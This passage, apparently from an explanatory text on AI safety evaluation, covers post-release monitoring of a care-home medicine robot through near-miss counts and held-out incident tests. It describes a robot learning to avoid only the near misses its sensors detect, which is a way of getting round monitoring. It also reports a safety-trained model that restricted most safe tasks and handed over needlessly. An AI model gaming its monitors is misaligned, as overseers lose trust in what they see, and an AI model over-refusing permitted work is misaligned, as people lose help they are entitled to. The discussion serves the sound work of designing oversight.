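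Tests of conversation also have gaps. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations looked for false beliefs and regretted actions, and the test with Reddit posts checked whether a chatbot sided with people who were at fault. Neither followed the same users for months, so neither can show how reliance builds up.

### Monitoring after release

At the target rate of 0.0002 injuries per trip and 200 trips a day, the medicine robot would injure someone about every 25 days. That is too rare for carers to notice a new problem quickly from injuries alone, but they can also count near misses. If residents normally have to jump out of the robot's way on 1% of trips, carers would expect about ten near misses in 1,000 trips, which take five days. Twenty or more would happen by chance in only about one in 300 of these five-day periods, so carers could spot a problem within five days.

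This warning works only while near misses and injuries rise together. If the designers also penalise the robot for near misses, it may learn to avoid only the ones its sensors detect. Carers should therefore record near misses themselves and regularly ask residents, including those who never complain, about the robot.

The designers can use each incident as a training example or a test, but not both. They should keep some incidents out of training so that they can check whether the robot has learned to avoid similar harm. Retraining also restarts the count of injury-free trips, because the earlier trips are evidence about the old policy.

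They should repeat the ordinary deliveries as well, because testing only the incidents wouldn't show whether the care home's robot had become too cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, it never went ahead without a necessary safety step in the tests that used sequences of images. But the share of safe tasks it restricted in those tests rose from 47.4% to 71.9%, and it handed over to a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have resolved itself, up from 7.1%.
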